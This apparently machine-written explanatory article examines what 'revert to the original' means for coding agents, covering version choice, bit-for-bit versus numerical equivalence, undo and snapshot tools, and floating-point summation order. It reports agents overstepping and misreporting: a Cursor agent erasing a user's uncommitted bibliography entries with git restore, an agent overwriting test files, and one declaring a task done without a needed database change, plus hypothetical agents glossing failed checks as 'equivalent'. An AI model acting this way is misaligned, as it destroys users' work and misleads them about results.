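# When a user says "revert to the original": exact restoration and numerical equivalence in coding agents

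## What can "revert to the original" mean?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands to carry out programming tasks. People instruct it in ordinary language and eventually ask it to undo a change. For a letter or a web page, that mostly means restoring the old words. For programs that calculate, the request is less clear, because two versions can both be correct and still print slightly different numbers. A user who says "revert to the original" may want the old text, the exact old numbers or only the old behaviour, and these can take very different amounts of work.

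Suppose a user has a program that adds up ten million sensor readings in a loop, and asks an agent to make it faster. The agent replaces the loop with a call to a library routine. It also renames a variable and fixes a bug that made the program crash on an empty input file. The program now runs much faster, but the printed total has changed from 204815963.271846 to 204815963.271844, and the user says "revert to the original".

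The two totals differ by about one part in a hundred trillion because of rounding. Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after each operation, so adding the same readings in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. The user may know this, or may suspect that the agent broke something. People undo changes for many reasons. *One Thousand and One Stories* (2021) surveyed 1,007 developers about why they had recently undone an automated refactoring, a restructuring of code that should not change its behaviour. Of these, 71.2% said the result was not what they had expected, 31.4% had changed their minds, and 14.3% had just wanted to see how it would work. They were using menu commands in code editors, not agents, but if they had told an agent only to "revert", it could not have told from the request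 which reasons they had.

### Which version is the original?

"The original" could be the file as it stood before the agent's last edit, before the session began, at the last commit (a version saved in version control), or in the published release. In the example, these can be four different versions of the file. If the bug fix was the agent's last edit, undoing one edit brings back the crash and leaves the new total in place, which is probably the reverse of what the user wants. Going back to the last commit may also erase an hour of the user's work from before the session.

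Agent software already keeps several of these versions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, saves a checkpoint before every user prompt, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, uses "original state" to mean the contents of the tracked files at the session's first prompt. It also describes a session in which the agent refactors a file after one prompt and adds tests after the next. Rewinding to the second prompt keeps the refactoring and removes the tests, so for a user who only disliked the tests, the original is a version the agent wrote.

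The verb "revert" is also ambiguous because it has a technical meaning in Git, a version-control system. `git revert` records a new commit that reverses the changes of an earlier one, and it won't run while the working files contain uncommitted changes. If the agent's edits haven't been committed, the command can't reverse them. An agent that removed those edits from the working files and then ran the command on the latest commit would undo work that the user had saved on purpose. Discarding uncommitted edits requires a different command, `git reset --hard`. Git's developers added a passage to the manual distinguishing reset, restore and revert when they documented `git restore`, because the names are so similar.

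Choosing the wrong original can destroy work. In a forum post titled *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes telling its agent not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on one of them, a bibliography. This returned the file to the last commit and erased several entries the user had added since. Neither Git's history nor Cursor's had a copy of them. This is one person's report, though a reply in the thread confirmed that the agent had run the command and called it a known issue.

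"Revert to the original" can mean returning a file to its starting bytes, or it can mean removing the agent's edit while keeping later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of undoing an agent's edit after someone else had changed the same file. Restoring the whole stored file erased the later work in all eight cases. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, it stopped without changing anything.

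The crash fix in the running example raises the same problem, except that the work at risk is the agent's own. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revises the software around a language model, with instructions to revert only the lines that caused a regression and keep the good parts of the same patch. That works when everyone knows what the harm was. A user who is upset about the total has probably not thought about the crash, and "the original", taken literally, includes the crash.

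### What has to be the same?

Once the agent knows which version the user means, it still has to determine which aspects of that version to restore. The table lists the main possibilities for the summing program.

| Kind of sameness | What it requires | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every byte of the source file is as it was | The loop, the old variable name and the crash all come back |
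| Bit-for-bit identical output | Every bit of the result is as it was | The total is the old one, including digits that the program does not print |
| Numerical equivalence | Results agree to within a stated tolerance | The new total passes if the user accepts a difference of 0.001 |
| Statistical equivalence | Over many runs, a stated test cannot tell the averages and spread apart | Relevant only if the program has a random element, such as simulated sensor noise |
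| Same visible behaviour | Whatever people and other programs observe is as it was | A report shows the same total to two decimals, in the same layout |

The term "numerically equivalent" has a definite meaning only with a stated tolerance, which is the largest difference a test accepts. The tolerance can be absolute, |new − old| ≤ *a*, or relative to the size of the old value, |new − old| ≤ *r* × |old|. The totals in the example differ by 0.000002, or about 10⁻¹⁴ of their size, so they pass a relative tolerance of 10⁻¹² and fail one of 10⁻¹⁵.

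Identical text produces identical output only if the input, the compiler or interpreter and its settings, the libraries, and the hardware are also the same, and the program does not vary from run to run. Output can also stay identical when the text changes, as when renaming the variable changes the source file but no bit of the total. In *A Novel Algorithm for GPU-Accelerated Particle-Mesh Interactions Implemented in the QUOKKA Code*, a paper on an astrophysics simulation code, He, Wibking and colleagues (2026) explain that comparing output bits before and after an edit lets them verify that a change that should not affect a test did not affect it.

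Identical output bits also guarantee numerical equivalence at any tolerance, even zero, except when an output is "not a number" (NaN), which floating-point rules treat as unequal to itself. Numerical equivalence does not guarantee identical bits, even at zero tolerance, because 0.0 and −0.0 count as equal but differ in one bit.

Numerical equivalence usually implies statistical equivalence. If every new run is within some tolerance τ of the matching old run, the mean and standard deviation can each change by at most τ. When τ is tiny compared with the natural spread of the runs, a test comparing the two sets is unlikely to detect the difference. Statistical equivalence does not imply that individual runs match, since two simulated climates can have the same average rainfall without sharing a single rainy day.

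Visible behaviour does not always follow this order. Output that is identical to the last bit can still take ten times as long to produce, and a user who asked for more speed will notice. A difference well inside the tolerance can also become visible. If the program raises an alarm whenever the total exceeds 204815963.271845, the old total sets it off and the new one does not. Printing fewer digits makes visible differences rarer but does not rule them out, since two nearly equal values can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. He et al. encountered this problem when they tried to make repeated runs agree by blanking out the last bits of each sum. With a safety margin of *M* extra bits, the chance of a mismatch in any one sum falls to about 2⁻ᴹ, which never reaches zero.

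When versions are compared within a tolerance τ, the choice of original matters because small differences can add up. Ten successive changes, each within τ of the version before, can leave the program as much as 10τ from where it started. An agent that checks its work against the last commit may therefore pass every check while the program drifts away from the published version. Requiring bit-for-bit identity prevents this drift, because if each version matches the one before, the last matches the first.

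### The same bits on which machine?

A program is deterministic if it gives the same bits on every run on the same machine with the same software. Giving the same bits on different machines is a stronger property. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out that people often conflate the two, in their paper on *OPEN-1B*, a language model whose training outsiders can replay and check step by step. A computation can give the same bits on every run on one graphics processor (GPU) but different bits on another model of GPU.

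The terminology is not settled, so an agent reading documentation has to check how each source uses its terms. He and colleagues call software "bitwise-reproducible" if repeated runs with the same inputs on the same hardware give identical bits, which Donaghy and colleagues would call determinism. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* (2013) lists identical bits from one run to the next as the most common definition of numerical reproducibility. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) requires only "consistent" results from the same data, code and conditions. Their press release, *New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), adds that researchers can in many cases expect exactly the same values, and otherwise results within an accepted range. A user who asks for a "reproducible" total may therefore mean identical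 bits or only close agreement. It is safer to say "deterministic" for one machine and to add "across machines" when the result must also match on others.

Some mathematical libraries let the programmer choose how reproducible the results should be. *Interface for Sparse Linear Algebra Operations* (2024), a design for routines that work on matrices made up mostly of zeros, proposes a range of settings. The default does not guarantee that the last digits will match between runs, and is often the fastest. Stricter settings may be slower, but they guarantee identical results under stated conditions, and the strictest extends that guarantee to separate programs and machines.

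If the library in the running example had such a setting, the agent could switch it on and get the same new total on every run. But determinism would not make that total match the loop's, and that mismatch is the user's complaint.

### Restoring text and restoring results

Restoring stored source code is usually easy. *Can You Undo It?* lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. A private source file normally meets all three. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that takes a snapshot in a hidden Git repository at every step that modifies files, so it can copy the old file back. Restoring the source usually restores the output too. Once the original loop is back in place on an unchanged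 machine, the program adds the readings in the old order and prints 204815963.271846 again, so no numerical tolerance is needed.

Reverting is less simple when something underneath the program has changed. For example, Python's *Misc updates to Whatsnew 3.12* records that from version 3.12 the built-in `sum` function uses Neumaier summation, a method that keeps track of what rounding would otherwise lose. In the forum thread *How to tell sum, in Python 3.12, that it is adding floats?*, a programmer adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1. The new method gives the exact answer, 9007199254740994.0, while plain left-to-right addition gives 9007199254740992.0. A hand-written loop still adds the plain way, so the upgrade would not affect the loop in the running example.

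But if the user's original had called `sum`, and the agent had upgraded Python during the session, restoring the file byte for byte would not bring back the old digits. To recover them, the agent would have to reinstall the old Python or depart from the original text by rewriting the call as a loop. The old digits might well be less accurate, too. *Numerical Reproducibility and Parallel Computations* distinguishes getting identical bits on every run from getting the correctly rounded answer.

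A request to revert can reasonably mean numerical equivalence when the library, compiler or hardware has changed. It can also mean this when the old code is lost and only a printed total survives. A rewritten loop that matches every printed digit may still differ from the original in the bits that weren't printed. In the running example, the user asked for speed in the first place and may want the old results *at the new speed*. A faster routine gets much of its speed from adding in a different order, so it may not be able to reproduce the old bits, and the user and the agent then have to agree on how small a difference is acceptable.

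### Two ways to get it wrong

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Offering a single word to someone who asks for a word that means happy may be too literal, since they may want several to choose from. Rewriting an essay's content for someone who wants it to flow better is probably too liberal. A coding agent can also read a request to revert too literally or too liberally.

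The liberal mistake is to deliver a result that is "close enough" when the user needed an exact one. Say the user has published the total, and an automatic check compares each new output file with the published one, byte for byte. The agent could copy the old loop back in a second, but it keeps the library call, explains that a difference of 0.000002 is only rounding, and reports that the results are equivalent. The agent is right about the arithmetic, but the check still fails, and the user now has to find out whether anything besides rounding changed.

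The opposite mistake is over-literal caution, which means following the strictest reading when it does harm and the user's purpose does not require it. In this case, the total goes into a chart with an axis marked in millions, the program runs every night, and the user only wanted to be sure that the answer was still right. To match the original total to the sixth decimal, which nobody was going to look at, the agent discards the fast routine and restores the old loop, which crashes on empty files. An empty file arrives that night, and there is no chart in the morning.

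## How does a coding agent put the original back, and what does it miss?

An agent can restore the old summing loop exactly only if some software kept a copy of it. The copy might be in version control, the agent software's undo history, a hidden repository of snapshots, or a saved image of the whole machine. If there is no copy, the agent can write the loop out again from the conversation. This is the least reliable method, and an agent can easily end up using it even when a stored copy exists.

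### Version control

Git has copies of the versions that the user committed or staged (marked for the next commit). By default, `git restore` overwrites the working file with the staged version, but the agent can name a commit to restore from instead. Git doesn't save edits that were never staged or committed, so the Cursor user whose bibliography the agent overwrote could not get the new entries back. It also has no copy of a file that nobody added to it.

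Git is often the fallback when an editor's own undo fails. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, a forum thread about a May 2026 version of Cursor, a user reports that a revert left the files unchanged. Cursor's reply confirms the bug and recommends running `git commit -am` before each session, then discarding the agent's changes with `git checkout .`. This works for files Git already tracks, but `git commit -am` skips new files, and `git checkout .` leaves any new files the agent created in place. It also discards edits the user made by hand during the session.

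If the agent has committed its edit, it can undo the commit with a soft reset, which moves the branch to the previous commit and leaves the files unchanged. Waghmare and Sufi tried this in several situations, twice each. After an ordinary commit, everything they measured returned to its earlier state. When the commit had completed a merge, the files came back but Git's record of a merge in progress did not. When a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's.

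### Undo records

Many agents keep a log of their own edits. OpenDev, the agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, records the path of each file it touches, the kind of operation, and the file's content beforehand. Its undo command reverses the latest operation by deleting a file the agent created or restoring one it changed or deleted. The log holds 50 operations. They can only be undone in reverse order, so a user who wants only the old loop back would have to undo the later crash fix first.

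The biggest gap is changes made through shell commands. When an agent changes a file with its editing tool, the tool records the change, but a command such as `sed -i` usually leaves no record. Anthropic warns Claude Code users about this. Rewinding in Claude Code also misses most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and it skips files that are links to other files, with a warning that gives the number skipped. Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after saving the last one, so a user who says "revert to the original" two months later may have nothing to rewind to.

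### Hidden snapshot repositories

Some agents save the whole working folder instead of logging edits, so that they also capture changes made by shell commands. OpenDev saves it to a hidden Git repository that is outside the project and shares no history with the user's own. This repository leaves out anything listed in the project's `.gitignore` file, which usually includes build products, installed packages and files containing passwords. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, deletes its hidden repository when the session ends and does not track files outside the working directory, according to its documentation.

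*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines such a repository with a record of the agent's conversation. The system takes a snapshot around every model call and tool call. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier point. The system then deletes the files that did not exist at that point, copies back the rest, and cuts the conversation off at the same place. The agent also writes a note to itself about what went wrong.

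On 82 long engineering tasks, rewinding both the files and the conversation raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewinding only the conversation lowered it to 43.9%, and restoring only the files gave 65.9%. The files-only result is relevant to ordinary reverts because Claude Code lets the user restore files and keep the conversation, and an agent that can still see its rejected attempt may well drift back to it. These rates measure task completion, not whether a user who asked for the original received the same bytes.

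### Whole-machine snapshots

A snapshot of the whole machine includes files, installed packages, running services and databases. If the agent upgraded Python and that changed what `sum` returns, this is the only kind of snapshot discussed here that would reliably restore both the old Python and the old code.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared restoring a full snapshot with restoring only the saved code changes, using snapshots from Daytona, the sandbox company where Graviet works. Graviet and Shah built a repair task that stored part of its progress in a database outside the repository, stopped it partway, and started new agents from three different states. Agents given the full snapshot finished the task in 4 of 5 attempts. Agents given only the code changes finished 0 of 5, as did agents that started from scratch. In the failed snapshot run, the database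 was restored correctly, but the agent declared the job done without applying the last database change. Because Graviet and Shah designed the task to need the database, the results show what a code-only restore can miss but not how often that happens.

Their main experiment had the opposite result. On five standard tasks with five attempts each, fresh starts solved 17 of 25, while returning to promising snapshots solved 6 of 25. This was partly because the snapshot method split a fixed budget among several agents, and partly because snapshots restore mistakes as well as progress, and the new agents tended to keep editing around the wrong solutions they inherited. Even with perfect copies of forty earlier states, an agent still has to work out which one the user means by "the original".

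### Retyping the old code

Retyping means generating the old code again instead of copying stored bytes. A language model does this one token, or short piece of text, at a time. If each token has a small, independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance of a perfect copy of *T* tokens is (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε at one in 100,000, a 200-token loop would come back perfect 99.8% of the time, and a 20,000-token file about 82% of the time.

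Real models can do worse than this formula suggests. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave eleven downloadable models lists of numbers, each about 28 digits long, and asked for Python code containing every number exactly. With 100 numbers, about 41% of runs were perfect, and one model made no mistakes. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs was perfect, even for that model. Limits on output length may explain part of the drop, and these were not the strongest models of their time. Still, success on short files is weak evidence that a model will copy long ones correctly.

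Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested something closer to reverting by hand. A model edited a document, and a fresh session of the same model then received the edited version with an instruction to reverse the edit. After ten such round trips, three of the leading models of early 2026 had lost about a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of 19 models scoring at least 98%. The scoring compared meaning rather than bytes, so 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe counted as the same. A high Python score is therefore much weaker evidence that a model restored the original file than that it restored the old behaviour.

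Copying errors are hard to see because they tend to be plausible. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) describes an earlier copying experiment in which models replaced the correct token with a likely one, or continued past the end of the passage. Suppose the old summing loop also added a calibration offset of 0.0173205081 to each reading, and the agent retypes it as 0.0173205. The code looks right and runs, but over ten million readings the total changes by 0.081, about 40,000 times the difference that the user complained about.

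Other slips change the file without changing the numbers. The agent may tidy a comment, drop a space at the end of a line, or turn tabs into spaces. Line endings can also change unnoticed, because Windows files traditionally end each line with two invisible characters and Unix files with one, and most editors display both the same way. These changes often don't matter, but a Unix shell script with Windows line endings may not start, and any of them will make a byte-for-byte check fail.

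The old code may no longer be in the agent's context. To save room, OpenDev replaces old tool outputs in the conversation with a marker showing they were removed. In *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built agent software that cuts the middle out of long command outputs. An agent that read the original file earlier may have only pieces of it left, and it can fill the gaps with plausible-looking code.

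Reversing the edit with search-and-replace avoids retyping the whole file, but it can change text that the original edit didn't touch. Gupta and colleagues point out that an edit meant for one occurrence may silently change every match. If the agent renamed `s` to `total` and now replaces every `total` with `s`, it will also alter a comment that said "total" before the session began. Gupta and colleagues' own tool rejects ambiguous matches and lists the changed lines after each edit, so the agent can check what changed.

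Zhuang and colleagues give an example of reconstructed files that behaved correctly but did not match the originals. An agent was repairing a library for astronomical images, and the task included six deliberately malformed test files that had to stay unchanged. The agent ran a script with the wrong setting and overwrote all six with valid images. In one run, it then made new malformed files. The library rejected them as it should, but their contents differed from the originals, and the run met nine of its ten requirements.

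Haque and colleagues recommend leaving exact copying to ordinary programs, and an agent can often do that even when the only copy is in the conversation. OpenDev, for example, saves each conversation to disk, so if the log contains the old text, a short script can extract it without the model retyping it. If the agent has to retype the text, it should tell the user that the result is a reconstruction.

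### What file snapshots leave out

Installed packages are the easiest thing to miss. When an agent runs `npm install`, it downloads packages into a folder that most projects tell Git to ignore. It also changes the file that lists their exact versions. A hidden repository that follows the same ignore rules restores the old list but leaves the new packages in place, so the project runs versions that don't match the list.

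Databases need their own undo method. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a database tool saved each update permanently before it returned, so a later rollback command could not undo it. When they created a table with automatic numbering and then deleted it, the database kept an empty internal table that had not been there before. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a database with named snapshots and a command that lists the rows in which two snapshots differ. The command ignores row order, which is normally sensible, but a program that adds numbers in the order it reads them could print different last digits for two tables that the command treats as equal.

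Zhuang and colleagues report that AgentRewind restores whether a file is executable but no other permissions, and that it does not restore empty folders. It deliberately leaves files of secrets as they are. If the working folder is itself a Git repository, AgentRewind restores the files' contents but not the repository's history, so any commits the agent made are still there. Only 2 of their 82 tasks had that layout, so we can learn very little from the high success rate about how serious this gap is.

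Restoring a snapshot of a machine does not undo what the agent did outside that machine. If the summing program has already uploaded the new total to a colleague's server, the total stays there after the agent restores the loop. *Cordon* (2026) is a system that holds an agent's file changes in a temporary view until it commits them. If it cannot undo an operation, it either blocks the operation or records that the agent went ahead. The agent can then at least use the record to tell the user which effects remain.

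### When the user has done good work since

Exact restoration is wrong when the file contains later work the user wants to keep. Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoUndo* on agents that modify their own supporting software, such as settings, tools and files. In each of 300 tasks, they made one change, then a later legitimate change, and then tried to undo only the first.

| Method | Later change in a different part | Later change in the same part |
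|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the state that the unwanted change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run an undo program written by a language model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros follow from the set-up, since a snapshot taken before the later change cannot contain it. The more useful result is that the limited snapshots did well. They also took up less space, averaging 178 bytes against 1,165. They did poorly when the later change was inside the same structure. For example, if another item had been added to the same ordered list, putting the old list back removed it. The undo programs, which are the paper's own method, never succeeded where the limited snapshots failed.

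These tests used data in memory that software could save and restore directly, so the percentages may not carry over to source code, but the principle does. For the summing program, the agent would save and restore the function that contains the loop, not the whole file or folder.

An agent can also undo its edit to a text file with a three-way merge, which compares the version the agent left with both the original and the current file. The first comparison gives the change to reverse, and the second gives the user's later work. The merge applies both the reversal and the user's changes if they touch separate lines, and stops if they overlap. The agent needs an accurate copy of the file from just before its edit, or it will mistake some of the user's work for its own. *Tracybot* (2026), a tool that traces code back to the prompts that produced it, takes a snapshot at that moment for this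 reason.

Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the whole file erased later work, while merging did not. They also tried a more cautious rule, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit and otherwise leaves it to the user. All three methods restored the original bytes every time when there was no later edit. The cautious rule always preserved later edits, but it then left the agent's unwanted edit in place, even where a merge could have removed it.

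An agent can first check whether the file still matches the version it left. If it does, the agent can safely copy the old file back without asking the user. If it doesn't, the agent should try a merge and ask the user to decide only where the edits conflict. The same check works in a database. Waghmare and Sufi restored an old value only if the row still held the agent's value, and if someone had changed the row since, the command did nothing.

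A merge can succeed and still break the program. *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for several agents working on the same files, describes one agent renaming a function while another adds a call to it under the old name. The edits are on different lines, so they merge cleanly, but the code no longer works. The summing program could fail in the same way if the user has added a line that prints `total` and the merge changes the variable's name back to `s`, because the new line would then refer to a variable that no longer exists. *Aegis OS* can run a compiler or another check on the merged files before it writes them to the real project.

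The image-library case shows that an agent can also go back less far. When the agent restarted from the beginning, it recovered the six test files but lost its finished repairs to the library, and all 26 such attempts failed. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before the bad script, kept the repairs, and completed the task.

### Checking the result

After a revert the agent should check what is actually on disk. Several cheap checks are available, and each has blind spots.

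| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `git diff` against a named commit prints nothing | The files Git tracks match that commit, apart from any automatic conversion of line endings | New and ignored files, most permissions, or the choice of commit |
| The file's hash equals the hash of the original | Almost certainly, every byte of that file is back | Its permissions, every other file, and the software it runs on |
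| A list of new and ignored files matches the earlier list | The agent left no extra files behind | The contents of the files on the list |
| A list of installed packages matches the earlier list | The named versions are the same | Different builds of the same version, or packages that the list does not cover |
| The program prints the old total | The old result is back for this input, to the printed digits | Digits it does not print, other inputs, and any text that does not affect the total |

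A hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even a single space gives a different code. To check a retyped file, the agent has to compare its hash with the original's, so it needs either that hash or a stored copy of the original to compute it from.

`git diff` with no commit named is especially easy to misread. It compares the working files with the staged versions, so if the agent has staged or committed its edit, the output is empty even though the edit is still there.

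All of these checks compare the result with the original, so they would pass even if the revert had erased the user's other work. To catch that, the agent can save a copy of the current state before reverting and compare the result with it afterward. For the summing program, if the user wants to keep the crash fix, the only difference should be that the old loop has replaced the library call. The saved copy also makes the revert reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that keeps the abandoned state after every return to an earlier snapshot, so an agent that restored the wrong "original" can go back and try again.

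## Why can equivalent code produce different bits?

An agent can change the last digits of a total without making a mistake, because rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition. Editing the summation loop changes that order, but so can recompiling the program, upgrading a library or moving to another machine. Some programs add in a different order on every run.

### Rounding and the order of addition

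In ordinary arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). This property is associativity, and floating-point addition does not have it. Walking Randomly's *Floating point addition is not associative* gives a short example in double precision, the 64-bit format that most numerical programs use:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, but 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 each need infinitely many. The computer stores the nearest numbers it can, which are slightly above 0.1 and 0.2 and slightly below 0.3. If it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, their errors happen to cancel and the result is exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 then gives a sum that rounds to the number printed as 0.6.

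If it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first, both additions round up. The jvns.ca post *why does 0.1 plus 0.2 equal 0.30000000000000004* (2023) shows that the exact sum of the two stored numbers lies halfway between two neighbouring double-precision numbers, which print as 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004. The rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is zero, which here is the larger one. Adding 0.3 produces another tie, which also rounds up, so the total ends one step above 0.6.

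Some software hides the difference. A comment on the Walking Randomly post shows Mathematica's equality test returning "True" for these two results, although their full digits differ. An agent checking whether two results are bit-for-bit identical should compare the stored bits.

### How large can a harmless difference be?

Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, give a worst-case bound that covers any order of addition:

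|error| ≤ (1 + u)ʰ × h × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, and h is the largest number of additions that any one input passes through. In a plain loop, the first reading passes through every addition, so h = n − 1. Pairwise summation adds the readings in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, so h is log₂ n, rounded up. For ten million positive readings with a total of about 204,815,963, the two bounds are very different.

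| | In sequence | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| h | 9,999,999 | 24 |
| Largest relative error | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Largest error in the total | 0.23 | 0.00000055 |

The two totals in the running example differ by 0.000002, and rounding alone could produce a much larger difference. If the library routine adds in pairs, most of the difference probably comes from the old loop, and the "original" total is the less accurate one. Many routines add in pairs. Pairwise summation is the default in the programming language Julia and the data library Apache Arrow, according to *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026).

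The loop rarely gets near its worst case, because that would require every rounding error to have the same sign, as *Reduced Floating-Point Precision Implicit Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. Hallman and Ipsen show that if the errors behave like random ones, the bound grows with the square root of h. For the loop, that gives an error of around 0.00007, ignoring a small constant factor. Real data can produce a larger error. If a stuck sensor reports 0.1 ten million times, a plain loop gives about 999999.99984 instead of 1,000,000, because for long stretches every addition rounds in the same direction.

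We can also judge these errors by how much the readings would have to change to produce them. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) proves that a pairwise total is the exact total of slightly altered inputs. With ten million readings, no reading has to change by more than 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its size, which is far smaller than the error of any ordinary sensor.

The relative error can be much larger when positive and negative numbers cancel. Intel's *Introduction to the Conditional Numerical Reproducibility (CNR)* gives the example of adding 2⁻⁶³, 1 and −1. Adding 2⁻⁶³ and 1 first gives a final result of 0, because the computer rounds their sum to 1. Adding 1 and −1 first gives the correct answer, 2⁻⁶³. Rounding alone can therefore change a result from 0 to a nonzero number, which a user may reasonably mistake for a bug.

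### What changes the bits, and when

The table lists the usual causes. The last column matters most for debugging, because a compiler flag can't cause two runs of the same program on the same machine to differ.

| Cause | What happens | When the bits can change |
|---|---|---|
| Order of parallel sums | Several threads (streams of instructions running at the same time) each add part of the data, and the program combines their subtotals | Between runs, unless the program fixes the order |
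| GPU scheduling | Many threads add to a shared total in the order they arrive | Between runs |
| Processor count | A different number of processors splits the data at different points | When the count changes, even on the same machine |
| Vector width | One instruction adds two, four or eight pairs of numbers, which go into separate subtotals | Between builds and machines |
| Fused multiply-add | One instruction multiplies and adds, rounding once instead of twice | Between builds and machines |
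| Compiler flags | Some flags allow the compiler to reorder arithmetic | Between builds |
| Mathematical libraries | Another library or version uses a different method | Between versions and machines, and sometimes between runs |

In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran one parallel sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different results, all of which agreed to 15 digits. When they forced the additions to follow the order of the loop, all ten runs matched. They also shuffled lists of random numbers before adding them, which changed the total by about 10⁻¹⁵ for a hundred numbers and by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³ for a million.

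On GPUs, the variation came mainly from atomic additions, which let many threads safely update one total but do not fix the order of the updates. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small neural network 1,000 times with one such operation as the only source of variation. No two runs ended with the same weights, though all reached a similar training error.

The number of processors can change a program's results even when runs are repeatable. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two GPUs and got the same bits when they repeated the run. Using four GPUs, with everything else the same, changed both the model's predictions and its training error. A user who moves a job to a machine with more GPUs may see the same kind of change even if the code is identical.

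The same program can produce different bits on machines with different vector widths. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) describes earlier work in which one build of an image-recognition program produced up to 26 different sets of output bits on 75 computers with Intel-type processors. The differences followed the generations of vector instructions. In the paper's own tests, however, four Raspberry Pi computers with three processor designs gave byte-identical outputs for all 1,000 test images. On one of those computers, switching to a different set of routines changed the output for every image but none of the predicted labels.

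Even on one machine, a vector routine can give different bits depending on where the data start in memory. Intel lists this among the reasons a single executable can produce different results. The starting address may change from run to run, so using only one thread does not guarantee identical bits.

Fused multiply-add became part of the floating-point standard in 2008, and NVIDIA builds it into its GPUs. It can change the result of a calculation such as 0.1 × 10 − 1. With separate multiply and subtract instructions, the product rounds to exactly 1 and the answer is 0. The fused instruction doesn't round the product before subtracting, so the tiny error in the stored 0.1 remains and the answer is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Some compilers use the fused instruction whenever the target processor has one. An agent that adds `-march=native`, a flag that tailors a program to the current machine, can therefore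 change the program's results without changing its source code.

The flag `-ffast-math` goes further and lets the compiler treat addition as associative, so it can split the running example's loop into several subtotals, much as the library routine does. It can also delete the correction steps from a more careful summing method, because those steps would always come to zero in exact arithmetic. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, point out that on GPUs the graphics driver sometimes produces the final machine code when a program loads, so a driver update can change the bits a program produces even if nobody has rebuilt it.

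Libraries are harder to inspect because vendors often do not publish the order in which their routines add numbers. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a method based on the size of the matrices, so adding one row to the data can change the last digits of the results for the other rows. Yang and colleagues worked out the orders cuBLAS uses by placing a large number, its negative and a tiny number at different positions in otherwise empty data, then checking whether the tiny number remained in the sum, as in Intel's example. They then wrote their own routines and matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 randomly chosen problem sizes. A bug in cuBLAS accounted for the other 60. So it is sometimes possible to recover old bits without the old library, but this takes far more work than most requests to revert would justify.

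### Sums that give the same bits every time

The fastest way to make a parallel sum deterministic is to fix the order in which it combines subtotals. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed sums of about four million numbers in 2024. The best fixed-order method took 0.2% longer than the fastest variable-order method on one NVIDIA GPU and 4.5% longer on a newer one. On an AMD GPU, a fixed-order method was the fastest. They concluded that there was no reason to let the order vary for a plain sum. Other operations slow down more when made deterministic. Adding numbers into scattered positions of a table took 161 microseconds with a deterministic method and 12.8 microseconds with a nondeterministic one.

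NVIDIA has since added a setting to its summing routine that lets the programmer choose how strongly it guarantees identical bits. The default gives the same bits on every run on one GPU. A looser option is faster but drops that guarantee, and a stricter one gives the same bits on different NVIDIA GPUs but takes 20% to 30% longer on large sums.

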